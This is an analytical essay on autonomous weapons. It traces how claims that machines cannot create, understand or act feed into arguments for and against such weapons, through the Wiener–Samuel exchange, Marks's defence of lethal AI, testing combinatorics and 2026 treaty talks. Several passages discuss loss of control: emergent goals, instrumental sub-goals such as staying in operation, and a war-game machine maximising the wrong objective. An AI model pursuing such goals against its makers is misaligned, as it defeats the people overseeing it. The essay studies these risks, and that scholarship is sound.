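# How beliefs about machine limits shape positions on autonomous weapon risk

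## Autonomous weapons and the machine limits in dispute

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones have been in service for decades. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing whether to ban or restrict them, and engineers, philosophers and lawyers have joined the debate. Much of it concerns the limits of machines. Some writers hold that a computer cannot create anything, cannot understand what its sensors detect, or cannot act as an agent. Others expect machines to acquire goals that nobody gave them. Writers on both sides use these beliefs to support a position on whether armies should build such weapons, but they often don't give enough argument to get from the belief to the position.

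### What the definitions cover

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So an officer who fires a missile at a particular column of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an officer who sends one out to look for tanks is using an autonomous one. A weapon with an override switch still counts as autonomous if it can attack without further input.

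The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines the same function by its mechanism. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person activates the weapon, and its sensor readings then trigger the use of force when they match a general "target profile", such as a shape, a weight or a radar signature. The user therefore cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). Such weapons can use crude technology and do not require AI.

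Three weapons show how far these words stretch.

- A landmine fits the ICRC's definition. Its sensor may be a pressure plate and its target profile a weight. The Pentagon's directive leaves mines out of its scope, although a mine fits the wording of the glossary well enough.
- The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It looks for a certain type of radar and destroys it. The operator has chosen a class of target and no particular radar, so the Harpy is autonomous under both definitions.
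- Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun against incoming missiles and aircraft. As Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes it, a person normally identifies the threats and fires. When too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the computer does both, and can still stop it. In that mode the gun is autonomous too.

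A weapon can select its target without thinking. A mine's pressure plate understands nothing, yet it determines which footstep sets off the charge. Doubting that machines understand is therefore no reason to conclude that autonomous weapons are impossible or far off. Horowitz, a political scientist, wrote in 2016 that such weapons did not generally exist, with the Harpy and the ship guns as arguable exceptions. The ICRC called them "already a reality" in 2025. Most of that disagreement comes from how each defines an autonomous weapon, since the ICRC's examples (mines, ship guns and some loitering munitions) all existed in 2016. Horowitz concedes that if homing munitions count as selecting their targets, autonomous weapons date from the Second World War.

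Both definitions leave out decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides to strike. In practice, there is little difference between these systems and autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, repeats a claim from investigative media that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, it matters a good deal what the people involved have time to check.

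This is why there are demands for meaningful human control, which means that people should know enough about each use of force, and have enough influence over it, to answer for it. The Pentagon's standard is looser. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. For most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the project before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at equipment, are exempt from this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need.

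### Create, understand, act

Capability scepticism is the view that machines lack creativity, understanding or agency, either in principle or for the foreseeable future. A sceptic can deny machines one of these capacities without denying the others, and each denial is a stronger claim when made in principle.

The first limit in dispute is whether machines can create. The strong claim is that no program ever could, because a computer only works through the instructions and data that people put into it, so nothing it produces is really new. The weaker claim is that today's software recombines what it has seen and will not come up with, say, an unfamiliar tactic. The strong claim appeals to writers on weapons because it seems to make the weapon's conduct the programmer's conduct. But Horowitz points out that a machine planning a military operation could weigh risks in novel ways, producing actions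 that are logical according to its programming but unpredictable to the people who carry them out. Whether this counts as creation is a philosophical question, and the actions would be just as surprising either way.

Of the disputed machine limits, lack of understanding comes up most in arguments about civilians. The strong version of this claim is that no amount of computation adds up to grasping what a signal means. The weak version is that present systems fail at particular tasks. Horowitz made a weak claim in 2016, when robots able to tell a person holding a rifle from a person holding a stick still seemed to be "on the horizon". Such a claim can stop being true as systems improve. Horowitz also reports an argument that mixes the two versions. Opponents of autonomous weapons say that these weapons will *necessarily* struggle with judgment calls because they are not human. In their example,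 a soldier might spare an enemy who looks about to surrender, while a robot would follow its order and kill. The word "necessarily" requires the strong version, but the example requires only the weak one, because a robot that was better at recognizing surrender and had instructions to hold fire would spare the enemy too.

Some people also deny that machines have agency. In the strong form of this view, acting, as opposed to merely moving, takes something no artefact can have, such as consciousness or free will. In the weak form, existing systems have no aims beyond their immediate task. The denial matters most in disputes over the responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. If a robot soldier executes prisoners, the programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no way to predict it. Horowitz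 sets out one reply, that the puzzle comes from picturing the weapon as an agent. On this view, the weapon is a tool, and the duty falls on the person who switches it on, as with any other weapon.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its lawyers insist that a human always makes the decision to launch an attack, however a weapon's promoters describe the machine's role. Their position concerns who is accountable for the attack rather than whether machines have agency, because the laws of war place duties on people. No discovery about what machines can or cannot do would change that unless states changed the law.

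The two strengths matter because a new model can refute the weak claim, which is about present systems, but not the strong claim, which is about machines in principle. A system that reliably told rifles from sticks would make Horowitz's remark out of date. A defender of the strong claim could still reply that performing well is not the same as understanding. But because the strong claim is compatible with any performance, it doesn't predict whether a given weapon will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. That prediction requires a second premise, about error rates, which a new model can overturn. Much of the trouble in this literature comes from writers who defend the strong claim and then draw conclusions that only the weak one could support.

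### The harms that writers have in mind

"Risk" has at least six meanings in these debates, and a belief about machine limits may be relevant to one but not another.

The ICRC expects misidentification, in which a system mistakes one kind of object or person for another, to become more likely as the surroundings become more complicated. A related problem is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those the system was built or trained for. A common cause of brittleness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. War makes both worse because the enemy tries to cause them with decoys, false signals and hacking. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than comparable machines in peacetime.

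A weapon can also identify its target perfectly and still do the wrong thing. A system's specification is the rules, objective or training data that define what it should do, and a specification failure is harm that arises when the system follows its specification but its makers wanted something else. Horowitz gives an example without using the term. The Harpy will destroy its target radar whether the radar stands on a military base or on the roof of a school. If it hits the school, the missile has not malfunctioned, because it has performed as designed, though not as intended. The Pentagon's definition of "failure", an inability to perform "as intended or designed", does not separate the two. The directive's category of "unintended engagement" does cover this case, since it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The directive's stated aim is to reduce such engagements to acceptable levels,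 and it states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

Interaction between systems is a separate danger because it can cause harm even when every system works properly. The usual comparison, which Horowitz repeats, is the 2010 stock market "flash crash," caused by high-frequency trading algorithms. Opposing weapons could trigger one another in the same way, and neither side can test its weapons against the other's software beforehand.

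Someone can deliberately use an autonomous weapon to kill the wrong people even if it works without error. The ICRC lists misuse, together with the spread of cheap autonomous weapons, as a concern in its own right. Even those who deny that machines have wills of their own have reason to worry about this, because a person can misuse a perfectly obedient weapon.

Escalation means that a conflict starts or grows without a decision by anyone at the top. The ICRC's 2026 paper names it among the main dangers. Machines could cause it by exchanging fire too quickly for officers to stop them. Horowitz also mentions the fear that leaders will find war too easy if they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and notes that people said the same about artillery and manned aircraft.

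"Loss of control" has the least settled meaning of the phrases on the list. The ICRC uses it for the worry that people will stop deciding who lives and dies, which happens even if the weapon works flawlessly. Other writers mean a machine that works against its makers because of an emergent goal, which its behaviour comes to serve although nobody assigned it, or an instrumental sub-goal, such as staying in operation, which it pursues because that helps with almost any other aim. Horowitz connects such fears mainly with machines that would plan whole campaigns, which in 2016 did not seem to exist even in research. The Pentagon's directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but such behaviour need not serve any goal.

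### One belief, two policies

People who share a belief about machines can still want different policies on autonomous weapons. Robert Marks, an American electrical engineer, and Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, agree that machines do not understand what they are doing, but Marks wrote *The Case for Killer Robots* (2020) and Sharkey has campaigned against these weapons for years.

| Writer | Shared belief | What he adds | Policy |
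|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Marks | Machines do not understand | A machine does only what people program it to do, and hostile states will build such weapons anyway | Build lethal AI |
| Noel Sharkey | Machines do not understand | Choosing targets lawfully takes a kind of judgment that machines lack | Ban weapons that choose their own targets |

Marks treats machines' lack of understanding as a reason not to fear a machine revolt, while Sharkey treats it as a reason not to trust them to kill lawfully. These are different risks, so both could be right.

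Nearly everyone in the debate also assumes that robots feel nothing. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose view Horowitz reports, sees this as an advantage because soldiers commit crimes out of rage and revenge, and make errors when they are tired. Opponents of the weapons see it as a drawback because soldiers can also feel pity.

### Where the law stands

The main forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its most recent protocol dates from 2003.

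Support for a new instrument looked strong before the review conference of November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to start negotiating one. Nine abstained, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The count is from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for new law, and his commentary favours that position. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol to follow the same year.

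They got much less from the conference, which ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate for the CCW's group of governmental experts to "elaborate" an instrument over 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states will decide only after the drafting whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that during the last night "protocol" became "instrument", then "negotiate" became "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were cut. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told reporters that the coming talks should sort out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states may keep under regulation (AFP, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

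Russia argued that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, already governs autonomous weapons. It also wanted any talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, describes the American position as leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with existing law. Directive 3000.09 is an example of such controls. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while American delegates sought a text everyone could accept.

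*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) puts the seven states and their supporters at about 100 countries. They answered that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Brazil's delegate added that these weapons are already in use and that the rules are late. It is not always clear which states belong to this camp. Bot Mutiny's two summaries place France and Germany among the states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October and among those that preferred a non-binding agreement in November.

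The ICRC agrees with those who consider existing law sufficient that current rules bind the users of autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before they attack. The ICRC even holds that these rules already prohibit some autonomous weapons outright. But in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it objected that existing rules "do not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits follow from them. That objection seems right, because if every government accepts the law but reads it differently, calling the law sufficient leaves each government to judge its own weapons. Defenders of the status quo can reply that all law needs interpreting, and that a state can review the legality of a new weapon before fielding it, as the Pentagon's directive requires. But general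 rules applied to landmines too, and states still found that they needed treaties specifically on mines.

The ICRC wants new rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and strictly limit the rest. A single government can still block such rules under the November mandate. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a separate process outside the UN framework, where no country would hold a veto.

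## The argument that a machine does only what it is told

One argument is that a machine originates nothing, so any intentions it seems to have are its programmers', and it therefore stays under their control. If this is right, much of the fear about autonomous weapons looks misplaced. The remaining danger is the ordinary one that people may build weapons badly, aim them badly or use them for wicked ends.

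The argument contains two inferences. The first is that a machine that produces nothing new cannot produce a new aim. The second is that the people who supply a machine's aims control it, which assumes that they also know what it will do and can stop it in time. Defenders of the argument mostly defend the claim that machines produce nothing new, but critics have had the most success against the assumption about control.

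### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) described the argument as the attitude of "the man in the street". On this view, machines cannot be original, nothing comes out of them that people have not put in, and people can therefore always interfere with them and change their policy. Wiener rejected all three claims. He wrote that machines could already go beyond some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

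His evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel at IBM. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each legal move. It counts things such as the pieces won or lost, how freely the remaining pieces can move and how many squares they command. It multiplies each count by a fixed weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats this program can use it forever. A learning program also records past games. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights fit its wins better than its losses, and then resumes play with those weights.

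Small changes in the weights can change which move the program makes. In his later book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener mentions 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible weightings for command, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose one move scores 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while a rival move scores 1, 2 and 2. The rival wins by 25 to 22 under the first weighting but loses by 20 to 23 under the second. Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but he did not choose the new weights or the move.

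After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them, and he reported that people who played against them found them original. In the book he answered the objection that the designer must have built in this unexpected skill. Wiener agreed that this was true in one sense, but replied that the designer need not have foreseen every habit the program picked up. If he had, he could have beaten it easily. Samuel lost to his program fairly consistently for a while, but he was no expert at checkers, and after some instruction and practice he could win again.

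A program that beats its own programmer shows less about originality than Wiener thought. A pocket calculator gives answers its user could not have predicted, and nobody calls it original. Losing to your own program likewise shows only that you couldn't work out its moves fast enough. But Wiener's warning depended only on speed. He allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it only after it had finished. An off switch is little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

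In Wiener's military example, the machine also has the wrong aim. He thought learning machines might well end up deciding when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Its makers would have to use a war game with a rule for who wins. If that rule didn't match what the country wanted, Wiener warned, the machine could win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He is blunter in the later book, where the machine pursues victory even by exterminating its own side, unless the programmers have written survival into the definition of victory.

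This example is consistent with the premise that Wiener set out to reject, because the machine has no aim beyond the one it was given. It wins the game as its makers defined winning, but the country still perishes, which makes this a pure case of specification failure.

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from infrequent malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. The intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that believing otherwise means believing in magic, or believing that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

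Samuel's reply is a good one to the part of Wiener's lecture that compares machines to slaves, on the ground that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The comparison works best if a capable machine has something like wishes of its own, and Samuel could fairly ask where those would come from.

The argument fails against the war-game machine because Samuel himself allowed that machines could have subsidiary intentions, derived from the programmer's aims by rules the programmer laid down. A plan to sacrifice the country's cities for points would be one, since it follows by such rules from the aim of winning. The term covers every aim that a machine derives from another, including the instrumental sub-goals that some later writers fear, so it cannot separate safe behaviour from dangerous behaviour. The rarity of malfunctions is also less reassuring when the stakes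 are higher, since a single fault in a machine that launches missiles could destroy a city, while one in a checkers program only loses a game.

Samuel kept to his view that machines have no will, but he did not think them weak. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his preoccupation with them almost paranoid. He was discussing a paper from 1952, when Wiener still saw no great harm in computers, partly because he expected them to remain severely limited. The only danger Wiener saw in them then was as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel also faulted him for treating difficult tasks as impossible.

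Twenty years without a catastrophe count against Wiener's general alarm, but less against the war-game example, because that warning applied only to a state that trained a machine on a game and then let it decide. Wiener also often blamed people. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the editor turned down. In the draft, he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else.

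### What Marks takes from the premise

Sixty years after the exchange in *Science*, Marks (2020) used the same premise to defend autonomous weapons in *The Case for Killer Robots*. He is an engineer who has worked in artificial intelligence for more than thirty years, much of it with military funding. He directs a centre at the Discovery Institute, which published the book and whose mission statement refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". That commitment may explain why he states the limits of machines with so little hesitation, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

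He first argues for building the weapons on the grounds that China, Russia and Iran are pursuing military AI, that treaties help only among honourable parties, and that advanced technology wins wars or deters them. None of these claims depends on a view about machine creativity. He discusses the limits of machines afterwards, to answer people who fear that such weapons will escape human control.

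Marks argues that computer programs follow their instructions "and nothing more", so they will never be creative. The usual story of a takeover supposes that an AI will write a better AI, which will write a better one still, until the result surpasses human beings. Marks replies that this series never starts, because writing a better AI takes creativity, and he calls the quest for such a "singularity" modern alchemy. He supports the premise that programs cannot be creative by appealing to authority, citing the physicist Roger Penrose, the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian, the computer scientist David Gelernter and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

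If the premise is true, it rules out takeover by runaway self-improvement, but not other ways of losing control. The war-game machine, for example, can ruin the country just by adjusting its policy to win more games, without ever creating a better machine.

Marks still thinks autonomous weapons pose real challenges, which people can assess once they set aside the idea of a machine takeover. These challenges are how much autonomy to allow, how to plan for unintended consequences, how to test the weapons, and how to develop countermeasures. He assigns moral responsibility to the designer and the user because, in his view, an AI has no more ethics than a toaster.

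Marks is franker about unintended consequences than his title might suggest. He writes that AI is brittle and that computer code does what people tell it to do, which may not be what they want. His best example is the German submarine torpedoes of the Second World War, which steered towards engine noise and so could turn round and blow up the submarine that had fired them. Crews began switching off their engines after a launch, and in later torpedoes the sensor stayed off until the weapon was well clear. Marks compares such repairs to Band-Aids and warns that other glitches may soon follow. Trained systems can surprise people in a different way. One network that had learned to tell wolves from dogs turned out to be detecting snow in the background of the picture.

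Marks also wants human supervision of lethal AI wherever possible, but he argues that total autonomy may be the only workable choice in some conditions. Two swarms of drones fighting each other may need to react within milliseconds. Supersonic missiles may arrive in such numbers that nobody has time to consider each one. An enemy may jam the radio link, or trace the signal and destroy the control centre. Rock and sea water also block radio. These conditions would probably apply to much of a war between two well-equipped states.

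He answers people who fear that machines will become unstoppable with the history of countermeasures. Radar exposed aircraft, and stealth then hid them from radar. He suggests that even chicken wire can contain a swarm of small killer drones. In these cases, one side stops the other side's weapons. An army whose own defences have begun firing at the wrong aircraft needs a person who notices the error and can halt the system within seconds, and no such person is available where supervision is impossible.

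### Counting the cases

The book's most useful technical point is about testing. Marks writes that the number of contingencies can grow exponentially as a weapon's complexity increases in even steps. This happens in "conjunctive" designs, where the subtasks all operate together. He recommends "disjunctive" designs, where the system performs one subtask or another.

Suppose a weapon has ten subtasks, such as navigating, avoiding obstacles and reading a radar signal, and each can meet four conditions. If the subtasks don't affect one another, a tester can check each alone, which takes 10 × 4 = 40 cases. If they interact, any combination of conditions may produce its own behaviour, so full testing takes 4^10 = 1,048,576 cases. In general, *n* subtasks with *k* conditions each give *n* × *k* cases when they are separate and *k*^*n* when they interact. An eleventh subtask adds four cases when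 the subtasks are separate, but quadruples the total to 4,194,304 when they interact. At one test a minute, day and night, the 40 cases take less than an hour, while ten interacting subtasks take about two years and eleven take about eight.

Testers don't need to try every combination if most faults arise when just two conditions meet. Ten subtasks form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of conditions, which makes 720 to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. However, the method misses faults that take three or more conditions to produce, and it works only for conditions that somebody has listed.

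In war, the weak point of this testing is the list of conditions to test. Suppose each of the ten subtasks can also meet a fifth condition that nobody thought of. Testers who checked every case they knew about would have covered 40 out of 50 cases (80 per cent) in the separate design, but only 1,048,576 out of 5^10 = 9,765,625 (about 11 per cent) in the interacting design. The missing cases may be rare. If each subtask meets its unlisted condition on 1 per cent of missions, independently of the others, about 10 per cent of missions will include at least one (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). But that estimate assumes the conditions occur by accident, and an enemy who discovers one will produce it on purpose, as often as possible.

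Marks accepts much of this. Developers can test self-driving cars on real roads, where hardly anyone is trying to make them crash, but armies have few wars in which to tune their weapons. He thinks AI works only where past experience is a guide to what comes next, a property he calls "ergodicity", and that an adversary will try to destroy that property. The Allies fooled German aerial reconnaissance with inflatable tanks, and protesters in Hong Kong shone pocket lasers into the cameras of facial recognition systems. He concludes that nobody will ever anticipate all the contingencies of a complex system. His remedies are narrow missions, disjunctive designs, simulations, field tests, and imaginative tacticians to devise test cases. He points to Aegis, a naval combat system whose operators choose among many narrow actions.

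For a weapon with one narrow job, these remedies reduce a problem of size *k*^*n* to one of size *n* × *k*. A missile that loses its radio link can still be such a weapon if it has to find only one type of radar. The remedies don't work for a drone in a swarm, which has to navigate, keep clear of its neighbours, choose targets and respond to enemy drones all at once, so its subtasks interact with one another and with those of every other drone in the fight. Nor can an operator pick from a menu of narrow actions when the reason for autonomy is that operators are too slow. The exponential claim therefore supports Marks's advice about simple weapons but counts against the most ambitious weapons he wants to permit.

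His supporters could answer that perfection is the wrong standard. Marks says that self-driving cars will always kill some people, and that the public might adopt them once they kill significantly fewer than human drivers do. The same comparison seems fair for weapons, because soldiers make mistakes too. But it requires error rates for both soldiers and autonomous weapons under enemy pressure. Field tests and simulations can provide those only to the extent that they resemble the war that follows. Wiener saw the same difficulty in training a machine on a war game.

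### Creativity and trust

In Marks's account, the danger from machines would come from creativity. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who use formal logic to model reasoning in machines, gave a reason for this view in 2018, arguing that a machine that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy. If they are right, denying that machines can create rules out one of the two conditions, and much of the case for safety then depends on that denial.

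The argument depends on special definitions of creativity, autonomy and trust. A machine is creative if it does something that surprises the people around it, given what they know and expect. It is autonomous if it always takes the action that benefits it most, and no computer could work out in general which action that is. Trusting a machine with a task means at least believing that it wants to help reach the goal and wants to do the task. If someone enlists a machine that is both creative and autonomous, it may want to surprise that person, and even a perfectly rational observer who knows everyone's beliefs can't work out whether it will. The observer has no more reason to expect help than to expect none, and so doesn't trust the machine.

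Bringsjord and Govindarajulu illustrated the idea with a theorem-proving program and three toy blocks. One agent wants to put block 3 on block 1, but block 2 is in the way, so it asks a second agent to remove block 2. In the first simulation, the first agent controls the second, which acts whenever asked, provided it believes that the first agent wants the goal and that the action is necessary. An observer can prove that the second agent will act, and so trusts it. The second simulation is the same except that the observer has no grounds to say that the second agent believes the action is necessary. The observer can therefore no longer prove that the agent will act, and no longer trusts it. A third simulation follows the theorem more closely, and the observer again cannot prove what the second agent will do.

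In the simulation with the missing fact, the second agent has not become any more creative, but the observer stops trusting it because they can no longer predict what it will do. Denying that machines are creative therefore doesn't restore trust unless it also helps people predict what machines will do, and Marks himself writes that AI will do things its programmer never thought of. If creativity means surprising people, a brittle weapon comes close to being creative.

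The theorem has limits. Its authors call it naive and expect sceptics to find the definitions ad hoc. They also use "untrustworthy" in a weak sense, to mean that an observer cannot establish that the machine will help, rather than that it will do harm. Many human colleagues would also count as untrustworthy by this definition.

"Autonomous" also has more than one meaning. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by using the word in a sense from moral philosophy, in which an autonomous machine is necessarily ethical. A loitering munition that finds radar targets on its own is autonomous only in the sense of the Pentagon's directive, not in either of these senses, so neither conclusion applies to it directly.

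### Inventions in 2026

When Marks wrote that programs would never be creative, the dispute was largely philosophical. There is now evidence from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, but noted that human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. Before that result, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described algorithms that formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help.

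OpenAI then released 372 much bigger results on 6 October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He says they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best solution to many optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages he posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical encoding unlike the standard ones in her field. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

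Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that this question has been seen since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

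A defender of the weak sceptical claim might still say that the models recombine what they have read. That is harder to say of a case reported by Quanta Magazine, in which AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. The model may have combined other things it had read, as mathematicians do, but the literature on the main point would have pointed it away from the answer.

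The proofs do not settle Marks's more specific claim that AI will never write smarter AI, because a model could be good at proving theorems and poor at designing better AI. But Marks derives this claim from the general premise that programs cannot create. If that premise is false, the claim needs separate support.

Someone who holds the strong claim about creativity can reply that the models' proofs add nothing new, because every proof is already implicit in its axioms. But the same is true of proofs by people, so by this standard human mathematicians don't originate anything either. A machine that originates nothing in this sense can still produce a construction that no specialist foresaw, so the premise that machines originate nothing doesn't guarantee that a weapon will do only what its makers expect.

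The mathematical results are not good grounds for expecting missiles to improvise, because they come from very large models and from a field with an unusually clear test of success. Wiener observed that a learning machine can take over any task that has a clear, objective criterion of merit. In mathematics, a proof checker provides that criterion and rejects a bad proof before anyone relies on it. War has no equivalent. Planners can invent a score, as in a war game, but a capable machine may then find an original way to maximize the wrong thing. If nobody reviews the machine's plan before the strike, nothing will reject a bad one.

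### Following instructions and being predictable

A system follows instructions if its program, training and inputs determine what it does. It is predictable if someone can work out what it will do early enough to act on it. The argument that began with Samuel's premise treats following instructions as if it implied predictability. Control also requires a way to stop the system while stopping it still helps.

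| System | Does it follow its program or design? | Can its makers predict what it will do? | Can anyone stop it once it is active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | They know what sets it off, but not who will step on it | Only by finding it |
| Early acoustic torpedo | Yes | Not reliably while its own submarine is making noise | No, though the crew can silence their engines |
| Samuel's checkers program | Yes | They know how it learns, but not which moves it will choose | Yes |
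| War-game machine | Yes | They know that it will seek points, but not by what plan | Only if someone notices in time |

The checkers program is harmless and the war-game machine is dangerous because of the differences shown in the table's other columns and the amount of damage each could do. Following instructions cannot explain the difference, since every system in the table does that.

A defender may object that a machine that follows instructions is at least predictable, since anyone with the program and its inputs can run a copy and see what happens. Simulation works this way, and it is a good answer for a simple weapon. For a complicated one, it requires knowing the inputs in advance, including what the enemy will do. Marks remarks that computer programs cannot carry out a sweeping analysis of other programs, alluding to a mathematical result that rules out a general method for determining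 how any given program will behave. It is still possible to prove things about particular programs, most easily when the program is small.

When a weapon has a narrow job, a short list of conditions and thorough tests, people can often know what it will do, and not only that it does what they told it. They know this because they have listed the conditions and tested the weapon. Skipping that work would be equally risky whether or not machines can create.

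Conversely, people can control something that does more than it is told. Marks quotes a description of Aegis as "a dangerous dog kept on a tight leash". A real dog has wants of its own, and nobody wrote its instructions, but its handler can usually control it by knowing its habits, training it and keeping hold of the leash.

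## The argument that machines do not understand

Marks and Samuel found the limits of machines reassuring, but another group of writers with similar doubts about machines is more worried. They argue that a machine does not understand its situation, so it will fail when the situation changes and therefore should not decide whom to kill.

Scientific American's editorial *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, which calls for a ban, argues that existing AI cannot work out what other people intend or generalize from experience in the chaos of war. It will therefore struggle to tell civilians from fighters, which counts against letting it replace soldiers. The premise is about existing AI, but a treaty would stay in force as software improved. Anyone who wants a permanent ban on these grounds has to show either that machines will not improve enough or that improvement would not matter. The oldest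 versions of the argument, from 1985, meet this requirement fairly well, partly because they hardly mention understanding.

### Missile defence in 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), needed software to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons that would shoot them down. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on programs for military aircraft, sat on the panel advising on this software. He resigned on 28 June 1985. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust such software. He had no general objection to weapons research.

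He began by contrasting software with most other engineering. If an engineer slightly increases the load on a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can learn a lot about the loads in between from a few measurements. In software, a tiny change in the input can send the program down a completely different path, and there are too many paths to test them all. Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They release a program when the rate of new faults has dropped to a level their managers can accept, and they fix the rest as users find them. Military programmers did this too. Some travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and others left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

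Nobody could make such repairs to missile defence software. It could not be tested realistically before a war, and the war would end too soon for anyone to correct the program. The program would have to recognize warheads and decoys that its programmers had never seen, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. It would also have to run on whatever computers and sensors still worked after the attack.

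Parnas did not expect AI to help. He most distrusted AI methods that collected rules of thumb from human experts and added another rule whenever the program got a case wrong. In his experience, nobody could predict the failures of programs built this way. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, since otherwise there was no expertise to copy.

His argument would also apply to a human operator, and it would still apply to a machine that understood everything its makers knew, because they did not know what the enemy's decoys would look like.

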